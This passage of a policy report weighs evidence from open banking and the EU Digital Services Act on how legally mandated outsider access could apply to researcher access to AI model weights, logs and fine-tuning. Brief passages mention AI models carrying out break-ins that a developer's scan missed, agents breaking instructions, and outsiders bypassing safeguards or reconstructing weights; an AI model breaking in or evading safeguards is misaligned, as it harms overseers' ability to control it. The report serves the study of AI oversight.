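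New York legislators introduced two bills in March 2026 that would avoid the dispute over Section 1033 by creating a separate right under state law. Banks would have to give third parties a free interface covering all consumer financial products and small businesses' accounts. Each violation could bring a penalty of up to $10,000, which could add up quickly when an app sends thousands of requests in minutes. Both bills were still in committee in June. If they pass, banks could argue that federal banking law overrides the state's ban on fees.

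## Did mandated access achieve what it was meant to?

Mandated access achieved only part of what regulators wanted. Britain's scheme handles about 40 million payments a month, and a study of finance apps in Europe suggests that access to bank accounts helps outside firms win customers. There is much less evidence that people got cheaper loans or better accounts as a result. Australia built an expensive scheme that hardly anyone was using at the end of 2023. Nobody can judge the American rule, because it never took effect.

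### How many people use open banking in Britain?

Open Banking Limited counted 40.16 million payments and 18.81 million "user connections" in June 2026. Third parties have started more than a billion payments since open banking launched in 2018. Joachim's *Open banking in 2025 now part of the UK's everyday financial life* reports 351 million payments in 2025, 57% more than the year before.

User connections are an imprecise measure of how many people use open banking. The company counts connections separately for each bank brand, so someone who links accounts at Barclays, Halifax and First Direct is counted three times. It also leaves out banks outside the nine groups under the CMA's Order, so someone who links only an account at a newer bank such as Monzo isn't counted. The first practice overstates the number of users and the second understates it, and the published figures don't show which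 error is larger. The FCA nonetheless wrote of "more than 16 million users" in *Open banking: a year of progress*. Open Banking Limited's *Open Banking Impact Report* put use at one in five consumers and businesses in March 2025, up from one in 17 four years earlier.

The number of API requests is an even worse measure of benefit. The banks received 2.81 billion requests in June 2026, or about five a day for each connection. An app that checks a balance five times a day makes that many requests even if its user has forgotten about it.

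Payments are better evidence of use, because a customer has to approve them, but there are still far fewer of them than card payments. Oxera reports that people in Britain made more than 20 billion card payments in 2021, and the open banking total for 2025 was less than 2% of that. In 2023 most open banking payments topped up another of the customer's accounts, paid a credit card bill or paid tax. In June 2026 about a fifth were automatic transfers between a customer's own accounts. These transfers are useful, since they can earn someone interest on money that would otherwise sit in a current account, but they don't show that shoppers are using open banking instead of cards.

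The CMA hoped for a large rise in the number of people switching banks, but this has not happened. Britain's switching service moved about 1 million current accounts in 2016 and about 1.2 million in 2024, and the cash bonuses that banks offer new customers could easily explain the difference. Open banking may have made switching less important, because customers can now add a better savings or budgeting app without moving their accounts.

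*Open Banking and Open Finance in the UK* (Murray and Buckenham, 2025) summarises research that the FCA commissioned from two consultancies. One criticism in that research was that fragmented oversight had led to a narrow focus on adoption figures. The £43bn in Open Banking Limited's *New analysis reveals £43bn annual open banking opportunity for the UK economy* (2026) is an estimate of what might be gained, not a measured result, and it comes from the company that runs the system.

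### Australia, Brazil and the EU

International comparisons are rough because each scheme counts something different.

| | Measure | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| UK | Connections, counted per bank brand | 18.81 million in June 2026 |
| Brazil | Active consents to share data | About 62 million in January 2025 |
| Australia | Share of bank customers with an active data-sharing arrangement | 0.31% at the end of 2023 |
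| EU | Authorised third parties | 529 at the end of 2021 |

A customer who shares data from three banks with two apps would probably count as three connections in Britain and six consents in Brazil. Even so, Brazil's total is impressive for a scheme that began sharing customers' data only in 2021, and it had risen from about 43 million a year earlier.

The Australian figures come from a 2024 review by the consultancy Accenture for the Australian Banking Association, which put the banks' spending at about A$1.5 billion. The banks had an interest in making the scheme look like poor value, and use may have grown since. But 0.31% means that a bank with a million customers had about 3,100 who were sharing data, more than three years after the largest banks had to start. Australia wanted to give consumers control over their data, and very few were exercising it. (For comparison, British banks put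 their own costs up to 2019 at £1.5 billion, according to Oxera.)

The EU has no equivalent of Open Banking Limited to collect user numbers from banks in every member state. In a paper discussed below, Rigby and Sharma cite a figure of 529 authorised firms, which shows that firms entered the market but not that customers used their services. Murray and Buckenham report that adoption in Britain is ahead of many comparable European markets.

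### What access did for apps

Finance apps were growing almost everywhere in these years, so a simple before-and-after comparison would overstate the effect of open banking. *Open Banking and Competition in Banks and Fintech*, a London School of Economics working paper by Ma, instead compares the same app in different countries. Suppose a budgeting app gains permission to connect to banks in Germany but not in Turkey, and its downloads then rise by 20% in Germany and 5% in Turkey. The 15-point gap is a better estimate of the effect of access than the full 20%, because an improvement to the app itself would raise downloads in both countries. Ma also adjusts for national trends and for each app's local advertising.

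The main sample was the 1,000 most downloaded finance apps in the UK and each of 19 EU countries. Permission raised an app's downloads by 17.4%, its revenue by 19.5% and its monthly active users by 19.2%. Revenue per user rose by only 3%, so most of the revenue gain came from having more users. The median app had about 100 downloads a month in each country, so it would gain about 17 more a month. Apps without their own permission that connected through an authorised firm also gained, but less.

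Ma's method assumes that nothing else changed for the app in the countries where it gained permission. That may be wrong, because companies choose where to use their permission. A firm entering Spain might hire Spanish staff and sign up Spanish retailers in the same month, and Ma would then attribute the resulting downloads to open banking. Ma found no sign that downloads were already growing faster in these countries before the permission. This is evidence against firms simply following existing demand, but it doesn't rule out an expansion timed to coincide with the permission. The true effect could therefore be smaller than 17.4%.

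Ma's pandemic results are less convincing. After the first lockdowns, downloads of authorised apps rose by about 15% relative to other finance apps. But Ma also found that early adopters of open banking tended to be younger and already successful apps, which might have done better in a lockdown anyway.

*Customer Data Access and Fintech Entry* (2024), by Babina and colleagues, compares open banking policies across 168 countries, 49 of which had adopted the main measures by October 2021. Investment in financial technology firms rose after countries adopted the measures. However, countries where people already trusted such firms were more likely to adopt them, and investors may have preferred those countries anyway.

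### Did customers gain?

Ma also scored each bank by how closely its 2018 app description resembled the 2023 app descriptions of authorised third parties. After open banking began, banks with above-average scores had 12.5% less lending and 9.3% less in deposits, relative to other banks in the same country. Larger banks accounted for most of the effect. The high-scoring banks may have differed in other ways, for example by having younger customers who would have moved to online lenders even without open banking.

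Customers do not necessarily gain when banks lose. If competition had forced these banks to offer better rates, their interest margins (roughly, the gap between what they earn on loans and what they pay on deposits) should have narrowed, but they widened slightly. The banks may have dropped their least profitable loans, which would raise the average margin without any customer paying more. Either way, the wider margins are not evidence that customers paid less.

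In World Bank surveys, people in countries that adopted open banking became less likely to borrow from formal institutions and more likely to borrow from informal providers, especially if they had low incomes. Ma warns that respondents may have interpreted "formal" and "informal" differently. Some borrowers may have found a lender willing to take them on, while others may have ended up with a worse one.

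The best evidence of benefit concerns loan applicants who share their data. Ma describes a study by Nam (2023) of a German online lender, in which data sharing increased loan approvals, lowered interest rates and reduced defaults. Yu (2024) compared British firms on either side of an eligibility limit and found that open banking improved lending to small businesses, the one market where the CMA had identified lack of data as a barrier. This is a good method because firms near the limit should be alike in most other ways, but the result may not hold for much smaller firms.

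Even here, all borrowers can end up worse off if data sharing gives the new lenders so great an advantage over banks that competition weakens, according to a theoretical model by He and colleagues (2023). This includes borrowers who keep their data private, because lenders may take a refusal to share as a bad sign.

### Two explanations for the disappointing results

Oxera blames the weak incentives that come with free access, and says even a bank that could charge would gain little by acting alone. A shop has little reason to offer payment by bank account if only half its customers can use it, so the first bank to build a better payment feature may earn nothing from it until the others follow. Oxera suggests letting banks charge for features beyond the legal minimum, or setting up joint schemes with common rules and prices. Its example of fast adoption is itsme, a digital identity app that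 uses data from banks and has been taken up by 80% of Belgians.

Murray and Buckenham support the first part of this argument, reporting that many banks treat open banking as a compliance matter. But free access did not prevent banks from building reliable interfaces. Open Banking put average availability, weighted by use, at 99.86% in October 2026. Oxera's argument better explains why banks added so little beyond what the rules required. Even that may be changing. Paul Horlock, Santander UK's chief payments officer, told a conference that the bank was starting to profit from going further than the rules require. The sum in the headline of Open Banking Expo's *Santander says Open Banking strategy is bringing hundreds of millions of pounds* (2026) is money returning to Santander, which is not the same as profit.

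In *Open Banking: A Case Study in the Benefits of Interoperability* (2024), a paper for Lawfare, Alexander Rigby and Chinmayi Sharma argue that mandates to share data will strengthen dominant firms unless governments first break up concentrated markets. Large banks can afford the cost of compliance, and they can copy a successful app or buy its maker. JPMorgan had bought or invested in more than 40 financial technology firms since 2021. New gatekeepers can also appear between the banks and the apps. The aggregator Plaid connects more than 12,000 financial institutions to over 5,500 firms, and each new connection makes it harder for a rival to compete.

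Their examples come mostly from the United States, where no mandate was in force. They show that a few firms can dominate data sharing under private contracts, and JPMorgan's later fee deals are consistent with this, but they don't show that a mandate makes this worse. Ma's finding that larger European banks lost the most lending suggests the opposite, though the study doesn't measure who controls the connections. Many of the apps in Ma's study reached the banks only through another authorised firm, so a mandate can free an app from the banks' control but leave it dependent on an aggregator.

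### Did the predicted breaches happen?

No large theft of customer data through the mandated British or EU interfaces has become widely known, although opponents had warned that opening bank accounts to outside firms would lead to data theft and fraud. Baker's 2022 review for the CMA also concluded that Britain had avoided the security problems people had feared.

That is reassuring but weak evidence, because firms don't always detect or disclose breaches. It also doesn't prove that APIs are safer in practice than screen scraping, since the Australian Treasury knew of no large breach at a scraping firm either. The stronger argument for APIs is that a thief can do much less with a stolen access token than with a stolen password.

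Rigby and Sharma cite figures from the internet company Akamai showing that attacks on financial firms' APIs and web applications rose by 257% in a year. The figures cover attacks of all kinds on financial services worldwide and do not show how many succeeded or involved open banking. Rigby and Sharma also point out that many more companies now hold customers' data, and some protect it less well than banks do. If criminals broke into a budgeting app's database, customers would lose their privacy even if the bank's interface had worked perfectly.

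Fraud is harder to assess than data theft. Criminals can persuade victims to approve payments without breaking into any system. The total lost to such scams is a poor measure of fraud in open banking, because most victims pay by ordinary bank transfer. A fair test would compare losses per £1,000 paid through third parties with losses on transfers of similar size made directly through the bank. Oxera's point about third parties' weak incentives to prevent fraud is a reason to expect a problem, but it doesn't establish that there is one.

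### Which designs went with better results?

Britain and Brazil have the strongest adoption figures. Both made their largest banks take part, let third parties start payments, and had an authority that could push reluctant banks. Brazil also required participants to certify that their systems worked, which Oxera thinks may have sped up adoption. Australia also had a common standard and a legal duty, so those two measures were not enough by themselves. It let outside firms read data but not start payments, and it left screen scraping legal as a cheaper alternative. Strict accreditation may also have held the scheme back, but use was still tiny almost two years after an easier route, sponsored accreditation, opened in February 2022.

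Other differences between the countries could explain the results just as well. Brazil's central bank launched Pix, a free instant payment system, in November 2020, and most Brazilian adults now use it. People already used to paying by phone may have been more willing to try other digital services. Britain started earlier than Australia and has a large financial technology industry. Four schemes are also too few to separate the effects of their design features, since even five yes-or-no features can combine in 32 ways.

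Changes within one country are more informative because most other things stay the same. When Britain relaxed the 90-day login rule in 2022, for instance, each bank could choose whether to adopt the change. A researcher could compare how many users the same app kept at banks that dropped the login and at banks that still required it. If the app lost 13% of its users every 90 days at banks that required the login and 3% at the others, the login would be the most likely cause of the difference.

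## Does the experience with bank data carry over to AI models?

Open banking is a good guide to how AI developers might resist or neglect a duty to give outsiders access, but a weaker guide to what would make such a duty work. Several of banking's remedies relied on customers wanting their own data and on records being much the same at every bank. Social media is a closer comparison. Since 2023, EU law has given researchers a right to data from the largest online platforms, and much of what went wrong in banking has gone wrong there too.

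### The argument from banking

The case for copying open banking goes roughly like this:

1. One company controls a system that outsiders need.
2. Their work may hurt the company, so it has a reason to give them poor access.
3. The company builds the interface and knows more about it than the regulator does, so it can provide poor access without anyone being able to prove it.
4. Banks were in this position, and access improved once the law said what they owed, someone measured it and a regulator could act.
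5. AI developers are in the same position, so a similar law would improve access to their models.

AI developers control access, if anything, more tightly than banks did. Before open banking, apps could still reach accounts by scraping, but outsiders have no similar way to see inside a closed model. There are also few frontier developers, which could make them easier to regulate. Rigby and Sharma mostly criticise concentrated markets, but they accept that a small number of gatekeepers can be easier to hold accountable.

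AI developers have reasons both to resist and to welcome outside evaluation. A critical evaluation can embarrass a developer or delay a launch, but a favourable one helps it, and Anthropic gave METR employee-like access without any legal duty to do so. Developers are probably most willing to give such access to evaluators they trust, and for questions where they expect good results. They have more reason to resist a researcher with an unwelcome question, much as a bank has reason to resist an app that tells its customers to switch banks.

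The gap in knowledge between companies and outsiders is wider in AI than in banking. A bank customer can compare the balance in her budgeting app with the one on her bank's website. An evaluator usually can't tell whether a set of logs is complete, or whether the model behind a research interface is the one the public uses. The developer may not know everything either, since Anthropic's own scan missed the fourth break-in by its models.

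The description of the problem carries over well to AI. It is less certain that similar laws would work, because the banking laws may have succeeded for reasons specific to banking. There is little direct evidence from AI on this question. *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* (Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson, 2024) found that work on the subject often relied on theoretical risks and benefits because hardly anyone had collected data.

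### Banking relied on the customer's consent

In open banking, the customer's consent determines whose data the app may read, for what purpose and for how long, and the app does not also need the bank's permission. Nobody can give the equivalent consent for an AI model. The weights are not any user's data, and a study of how a model treats different dialects concerns everyone who speaks them, including people who have never used the model.

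Logs are a partial exception. A user could agree to share her conversations, much as she shares her bank transactions, and a social scientist could learn something from 500 volunteers who did so. But volunteers may differ from other users, and if a model does something dangerous once in a million conversations, 500 people are very unlikely to have seen it.

PSD2's rule that banks could not insist on a contract carries over less well to AI models, because there is no customer to authorize a researcher's access. Somebody else has to decide whether each study is legitimate, and every such decision takes time and can be mistaken.

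Researchers also lack the leverage that Plaid's many users gave it over JPMorgan.

### Research needs vary, and models change quickly

Every bank records a transaction with a date, an amount and a payee, but research on AI models has no such standard unit. One researcher wants to know how likely the model was to choose each word, another wants to fine-tune it, and a third wants to search its training data. Kembery and colleagues call existing lists of access types provisional, because future models may allow new types. They also warn that the term "spectrum" of access wrongly implies that each step makes a model more useful by a predictable amount.

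A detailed list of required data, like the one in the CFPB's rule, would therefore suit AI less well than it suited banks. Uptime would also be a weaker measure of the quality of access, because a research interface could work 99.9% of the time and still lack the one function a study needs. A parity rule would carry over better, because outsiders would get new tools whenever the developer's own staff did. Common standards would still save work on routine matters, such as how researchers prove their identity and how the interface records which model version they used.

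Models also change much faster than bank accounts. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025 and Sonnet 4.5 that September, so a researcher who waited four months for access to the first would have started work about when the second came out. The results could still be useful, since people keep using older models and newer ones may share their faults.

Britain got all nine banks to comply by setting new deadlines until they did. That approach would be useless for testing AI models before release, but it might be tolerable for studies of released models if the developer keeps old versions available, as Bucknall and Trager recommended.

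### A stolen model cannot be recalled

A bank can cancel a stolen access token and refund missing money. Nobody can take back a leaked transaction history, but the leak mostly harms the people whose transactions it contains.

A copy of a frontier model's weights could spread around the world, and anyone who had it could remove the safeguards. As Kembery and colleagues note, a poor access decision anywhere creates risks everywhere, and those risks can last indefinitely.

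Each additional organisation that holds a model's weights makes a leak more likely. Suppose each had a 1% chance of losing them in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak that year would be about 5% with five organisations and 87% with 200. The EU could authorise more than 500 firms to use bank interfaces because a failure at one of them did not endanger the customers of all the rest.

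Open banking's relatively easy entry and its reliance on insurance are therefore bad examples to follow when giving researchers model weights. Britain has had no known large open banking breach, but that is weak evidence that sharing weights would be safe.

Both carry over better to structured access, where the weights stay with the developer. Kembery and colleagues suggest interfaces that allow more uses but that the developer can still switch off, such as fine-tuning through an API. Even these offer limited protection, because users can sometimes work out one part of a model from their access to another.

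### Evaluators publish findings instead of selling a service

A third-party provider's revenue pays for its licence, its insurance and the staff who complain to regulators. The firms that lost customers to the 90-day login rule could show their losses, and Britain and the EU eventually changed the rule. An academic whose access keeps failing may pick another topic instead of complaining.

Free access also helped app makers more than it would help researchers. App makers with free data can try to make money from their users, but research groups still have to find someone to pay for their staff and computing. This weakens the lesson that enough outsiders will come forward once the law gives them access.

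The number of users would also matter less for a scheme that gave researchers access to AI models. Low take-up was a failure for Australia's scheme because the government had built it for bank customers in general. An AI scheme with only ten research teams could be well worth its cost if one team found a serious flaw.

A developer can also resist by giving an evaluator excellent access and then controlling what the evaluator may publish about the results, as Anthropic's veto over one of METR's reviews would have allowed. Budgeting apps don't publish findings about banks, so the open banking laws didn't need to protect publication and offer no lesson on how to do it.

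### A closer case: researchers and online platforms

Social media researchers are in a position much more like that of AI researchers. They choose their own questions and publish their findings, and no single user can consent on behalf of a platform. They also used to depend on the companies' goodwill. X, then called Twitter, withdrew its free research API in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used tool for studying its platforms, a year later (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*).

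The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) replaced goodwill with a legal duty. The duty covers online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, about 10% of the population. Article 40 gives researchers two rights:

- Under Article 40(12), in effect since 2023, they can get data that are already public on the platform, such as posts, by applying directly to the company.
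- Under Article 40(4), in full effect since October 2025, they can get internal data, such as records of which posts a platform demoted, by applying to a regulator.

In both cases the research must help people understand "systemic risks" in the EU. These include the spread of illegal content and harm to elections, public health or fundamental rights. Researchers must be independent of commercial interests and able to protect the data, and they may ask only for what their study needs.

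Article 40 is a fair test of whether companies will cooperate with researchers they did not choose. It cannot show how to keep a model secure, because nothing that platforms have to hand over is as dangerous to lose as the weights of a frontier model.

### How X handled requests for public data

In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million for breaking the Digital Services Act, including €40 million for failing to give researchers required access to data. Republicans on a US congressional committee released the decision, making the Commission's reasons public. *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) analyses the decision.

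For the first five months of the duty, X had no defined process for assessing applications and granted none. In May 2024 it accepted 4.7% of applications. X mentioned only three employees who worked on the requests, all part-time. It sometimes asked an applicant for more information on one point and then rejected the application on another. It could take more than a month to reply, but required applicants to answer within two weeks.

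X also steered rejected researchers towards its paid API. A commercial package equivalent to the access that accepted researchers received cost at least $5,000 a month, so a rejected team would have had to pay at least $60,000 for a year-long project. The Commission decided that charging for access to public data, particularly without a dedicated alternative for researchers, unlawfully restricted research. The DSA does not mention cost. Neither does Section 1033, and American banks used that omission to argue for fees.

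A third-party provider would recognize the slow replies, repeated demands for paperwork and high prices. It would also recognize the difficulty of telling obstruction from neglect. X might have assigned only three part-time reviewers because it wanted to keep researchers out, or merely because nobody there thought the work was important.

X read the law's purpose as covering only research that was "directly and exclusively" about systemic risks in the EU. Marsh and Seiling give the example of an American researcher collecting posts about elections in several countries, some of them in the EU. X could have objected that the researcher was outside Europe, that some posts were not about the EU, and that the study concerned people who misused X rather than X's own systems. The Commission rejected this reading and accepted that many kinds of research can qualify. Banking had no close parallel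 to this dispute, because the customer decided what she wanted the app to do, which left the bank less room for such arguments.

In its decision, the Commission also reversed the usual view of scraping by telling X to stop forbidding it in its terms. Unlike scraping a bank account, scraping public posts requires nobody's password, and it lets researchers check whether the official interface leaves anything out. Eligible researchers do not need to ask permission first, although X may block them until they show that they qualify.

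### Access that leaves out the important data

A researcher whose application is approved can still receive poor data. Bekavac and Palmieri (2026), in *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*, describe an audit that tested this on Instagram and TikTok. They set up accounts during the 2024 American and 2025 German elections, recorded everything the platforms showed those accounts, and then requested the same posts through the official research interfaces.

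On Instagram, a rule that excluded accounts with too few followers removed 49.35% of the posts the test accounts had seen. New content could take up to four days to reach the interfaces, so Instagram stories, which disappear after 24 hours, never appeared there. Within weeks, 17.7% to 23.3% of the TikTok posts had become unavailable, and the rate was about twice as high for political posts. TikTok's interface supplied only 32 of the 186 pieces of information that its website sends to a user's browser with a post. The missing information included labels showing how the platform had moderated or demoted the post.

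This resembles the case of National Australia Bank, whose interface worked but left out or misreported credit limits. The gaps in the platforms' data do more damage to research, however, because they are not random. Researchers studying harmful content need to see posts that broke the rules and reached millions of people before TikTok removed them, but those posts are missing. The moderation labels are missing too, so the data show what users did but little of what the company did in response.

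The same could happen with AI logs. If a developer deleted the conversations its safety filters had blocked and shared only the rest, a researcher might conclude that hardly anyone asks for help with weapons.

Bekavac and Palmieri could measure the gaps because they could see for themselves what the platforms showed to users. An AI evaluator could similarly buy ordinary API access and compare the model's answers with those it gives through the access provided to researchers. But the evaluator couldn't check a closed model's internal activity this way, because there is no public version to compare with what the developer provides.

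### Has enforcement fixed the problems?

X has promised free access, faster decisions and terms that no longer forbid eligible researchers to scrape, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (16 July 2026). X has six months to make these changes, and an independent audit will follow. Even if X meets that timetable, researchers will have waited more than three years since the duty to provide access took effect.

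The board of national regulators that advises the Commission thought the plan insufficient, mainly because of its audit provisions. The Commission accepted it anyway, after clarifying several points. The board's concern seems justified, because an auditor could confirm that X has an application form and charges no fee without checking whether the data are complete. According to Bekavac and Palmieri, X had already replaced an auditor who wrote a critical report on its handling of systemic risks.

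X is also asking the EU's General Court to annul the fine. The US Justice Department applied in September 2026 to support the company's case, according to *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026). Banks also fought access in court, but the EU's national regulators were mostly dealing with banks in their own countries. Many leading AI developers are American, so a European access duty could meet the same opposition from the US government.

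Meta and TikTok are at an earlier stage. The European Commission opened its investigation of TikTok in February 2024 and of Meta two months later. In October 2025, it preliminarily found that neither appeared to give researchers adequate access to public data (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). SCL's *European Commission finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025) says the Commission objected to burdensome procedures that often left researchers with partial or unreliable data. Meta denied breaking the law, according to RTÉ's *EU finds Meta and TikTok in breach of transparency rules*.

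These findings are preliminary, and the Commission appears not to have made a final decision on researcher access at either company. On 30 November 2026, it accepted binding commitments from Meta on two other findings, which concern how users report illegal content and challenge moderation decisions. The Commission's announcement, *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*, does not mention researchers.

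### The slower route to internal data

The Commission set out the procedure for internal data in a delegated act, a law that fills in the details of another, in July 2025. It works like this:

1. The researcher applies through an online portal to a Digital Services Coordinator, the national regulator for the DSA. She can choose the one in her own country or the one where the platform has its EU base, which for many large platforms is Ireland.
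2. The coordinator in the platform's country decides, normally within 80 working days. It checks seven conditions, including that she belongs to a research organisation, discloses her funding, can keep the data secure and will publish her results free of charge.
3. If she meets them, the coordinator makes her a "vetted researcher" for that project and sends the platform a formal request. The platform can ask for changes if it does not have the data, or if releasing them would seriously endanger its security or trade secrets.
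4. The platform provides the data through an API or a secure computing environment. HAKOM's *Verified Researchers and Data Access*, from the Croatian regulator, explains that it must also supply documentation, including a record of changes to the data.
5. The coordinator can end the access if she no longer meets the conditions, as Mondaq notes in a guide to the Irish procedure.

One research team applied for TikTok data on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened. Its application was rejected on 19 February 2026 for failing five of the seven conditions. According to DSA Observatory's *If at first you don’t succeed* (2026), the team had not proved that its members qualified as vetted researchers, nor adequately shown that they were independent of commercial interests and could keep the data secure. Two members had taken part in an earlier pilot that discussed this procedure. One case can't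 show whether the standard is too high or the application was weak, but if people with that preparation failed so many conditions, newcomers will probably struggle.

By May 2026, researchers had filed almost 50 requests but had not yet received any data, a Commission official acknowledged in Brandstätter (2026), *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*. The official thought the process was improving as guidance developed. That month, the Commission and several national coordinators met the platforms to prepare for the first requests.

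Nearly seven months without a success is a poor start, although some delay is normal in a new system. Much of the early delay came from the approval process, before the platforms had much chance to obstruct researchers. Regulators created obstacles in banking too, through the 90-day rule and Australia's demanding accreditation. But a payment firm needs only one licence to connect to banks across the EU, whereas a researcher needs new approval for each project, largely because the access doesn't rest on a customer's consent.

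### Article 40 now covers ChatGPT

In August 2026, the Commission added ChatGPT to its list of very large search engines (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). A newly listed service has four months to comply with the DSA, so OpenAI's duties to researchers begin in December. The DSA has no category for large AI services, and Bruns (2026) reports in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* that ChatGPT qualified as a search engine because it now includes search functions.

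The AI laws themselves contain no such right, so this is the closest thing to a test of mandated researcher access at an AI developer. Its scope is uncertain. The right to public data may yield little, because most ChatGPT conversations are private. The right to internal data could matter more, but neither the DSA nor the delegated act defines "data". Annabell (2026) argues in *Regulating a floating signifier* that platforms have exploited this gap by taking the word to mean anonymised, aggregated datasets that they have defined in advance.

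A social scientist could now ask for records of how often ChatGPT refuses requests written in different dialects, and argue that unequal treatment is a risk to fundamental rights. OpenAI might reply that it keeps no such dataset, or that only conversations involving a web search are covered. A request for the model's weights, or for permission to fine-tune it, would require a much broader definition of "data".

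## What would a mandate have to specify for weights, logs and fine-tuning?

A mandate would have to specify what researchers can do with a model, as well as what the developer must hand over. Otherwise a company could claim to have complied after supplying weights with no computer to run them, logs without the worst conversations, or fine-tuning access to a model that hardly anyone still uses. The mandate would also have to specify which version researchers can run, how many times and for how long.

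### The security risks of letting outsiders in

Developers' best reason for limiting access is security. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), written for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, maps the risks. It draws on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, including evaluators and AI company staff. Google supported the project.

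They list seven risks: theft of the model, someone learning enough about how the developer built it to make a similar one, tampering, bypassing of safeguards, accidental exposure, stolen login details, and access that stays open after its end date. Any of these could lead to harmful use of the model. They rate each risk as high, medium or low for different kinds of access. "High" means that an attack would be much harder without that access.

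| Kind of access | Dangers rated high |
|---|---|
| Asking questions and reading the answers | Bypassing safeguards |
| Reading weights and internal activity | Theft, accidental exposure |
| Changing weights or internal activity, including by fine-tuning | Tampering, bypassing safeguards, harmful use, access that outlasts its end date |
| Training data | Building a similar model, accidental exposure |
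| Results of the developer's tests | Accidental exposure |

Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative, and some of the threats are still hypothetical. The framework covers contractual access to closed models, so it leaves out inspections by regulators. It also has no category for logs of user conversations.

The recommended controls include background checks on evaluators and limits on API use. The developer is responsible for every technical control on the list, which is sensible, but a reluctant developer could use these controls to obstruct research. For example, a query limit makes it harder to copy a model by collecting its answers, but it can also stop a study halfway. The CFPB's 2024 rule handled a similar problem by requiring banks to tie each refusal to a specific risk. An AI mandate could require developers to name the risk behind each limit and explain why a looser limit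 would not be enough.

### Weights: the means to run them matter more than a copy

Researchers need a model's weights mainly to study how it produces its answers. In 2023, one researcher told Bucknall and Trager that this work required "everything", including the code that runs the model. Another thought outsiders could trace parts of a model's structure without seeing the values of its weights, but a third objected that even this would reveal much of the design.

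The main danger is theft. Hurel and colleagues cite LLaMA, a language model that Meta sent to approved researchers in 2023. The full model, including its weights, soon appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network.

Many universities could do little with a copy of the weights anyway. A model with 530 billion parameters (individual weights) takes up about a terabyte of memory, according to *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024). Running it would require at least 13 specialised chips with 80 gigabytes each, and someone to make them work together. The paper also surveyed 184 studies of models' internals. Of those published since February 2023, 60.6% used models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores 25%, although much better models with public weights were available. The cost and difficulty of running large models probably explain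 part of this. A duty to provide weights would therefore need to include the means to run them, and there are three main ways to let researchers run a model without giving them a copy.

| Arrangement | What it offers | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection on the developer's premises | Potentially the same tools as staff | Room for few people; the developer can watch the tests |
| Remote experiments through an interface | Many researchers can read and change internal activity | Whoever runs the server can see the experiments; the results may help someone rebuild the model |
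| Secure enclave | The developer and the evaluator can each keep their material secret | Only small trials so far; a lot of legal work and code review |

Working on the developer's premises suits a two-week inspection better than a two-year research project. It also exposes the evaluator's methods to the developer. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) points out that any test run on the developer's servers has this problem. A developer that saw the questions could train its next model on them, deliberately or by accident. The European Commission's inspectors can make a developer switch off its logging, but other evaluators would need a similar right.

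Remote experiments already work for models with public weights. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a research service developed at Northeastern University in the United States, runs them like this:

1. The researcher writes a short program on her own computer that describes which parts of the model to read or change. She might switch on three particular neurons, for example, to see whether the model completes a sentence with "lie" instead of "truth".
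2. Software called NNsight turns the program into a list of operations and sends it to NDIF's servers, where the model is already running.
3. The servers run the model with her changes, which do not affect anyone else using it.
4. She gets back only the values she asked to save.

NDIF describes this as studying a model "without taking custody of the weights". The service is free for researchers, according to NDIF's *The Fabric*. It does not host closed models such as Claude, but Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues think companies could feasibly offer the same kind of access, technically speaking.

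The developer would still have to control what leaves the server. Bucknall and Trager warn that someone with full access to a model's internal activity can approximate its weights. A cap on downloads would help. At one gigabyte a day, copying a one-terabyte model would take almost three years, though a thief might rebuild something useful sooner. The cap would also slow honest researchers who need to save a lot of internal activity, so it should vary by project.

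A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer that encrypts everything in its memory, so that even the computer's owner cannot read it. The chip uses secret numbers stored in it at the factory to sign a digital fingerprint of the software it is running. Before the developer sends in the model and the evaluator sends in the test questions, each checks this fingerprint to confirm that the enclave is running the software they agreed on, a process known as attestation.

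*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, November 2026) describes using an enclave to test a closed Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, encrypted questions from a reserve set that no model had processed, and assessed the answers. The setup kept the questions hidden from Google and the weights hidden from AVERI. Singapore's AI safety institute tested the same model with its own private questions.

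This was an advance on an earlier trial by the software nonprofit OpenMined, Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute. Trask and colleagues disclose that the earlier trial used GPT-2, a model from 2019, and five rows of data. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) nonetheless presents it as a success for evaluating frontier models, in which each side could approve or refuse every computation.

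The Gemini pilot had weaknesses too. Google supplied the model, the cloud computer and the service that verified the attestation, so the evaluators had to trust the company whose model they were testing. AVERI knew and accepted that they could not inspect all of Google's code. The model ran on a single chip, whereas frontier models need many, and *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) warns that trusted output from one chip may not give auditors enough information. The pilot showed how to keep a test secret, but it collected only the model's answers, so it did not show how to study a model's internals in an enclave.

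Protecting the model in an enclave takes less than 5% more computing power, according to Trask and colleagues. The bigger burden is legal agreements and code review, which a reluctant developer could drag out for months. Whoever sets up the enclave can also switch it off. If researchers run experiments remotely, the developer could open only a few of the model's layers or approve each program by hand. If they work on the developer's premises, it could provide the weights on a computer too slow to run them.

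To rule this out, the mandate could require that researchers be able to run the model at a workable speed, read and change its internal activity at any layer, and calculate gradients. The developer could then choose any arrangement that allowed all of this.

### Logs: who chooses the records?

Logs let researchers study what a model does in real use. A social scientist could measure how often it refuses requests in different dialects, and an evaluator could look for cases where an AI agent broke its instructions.

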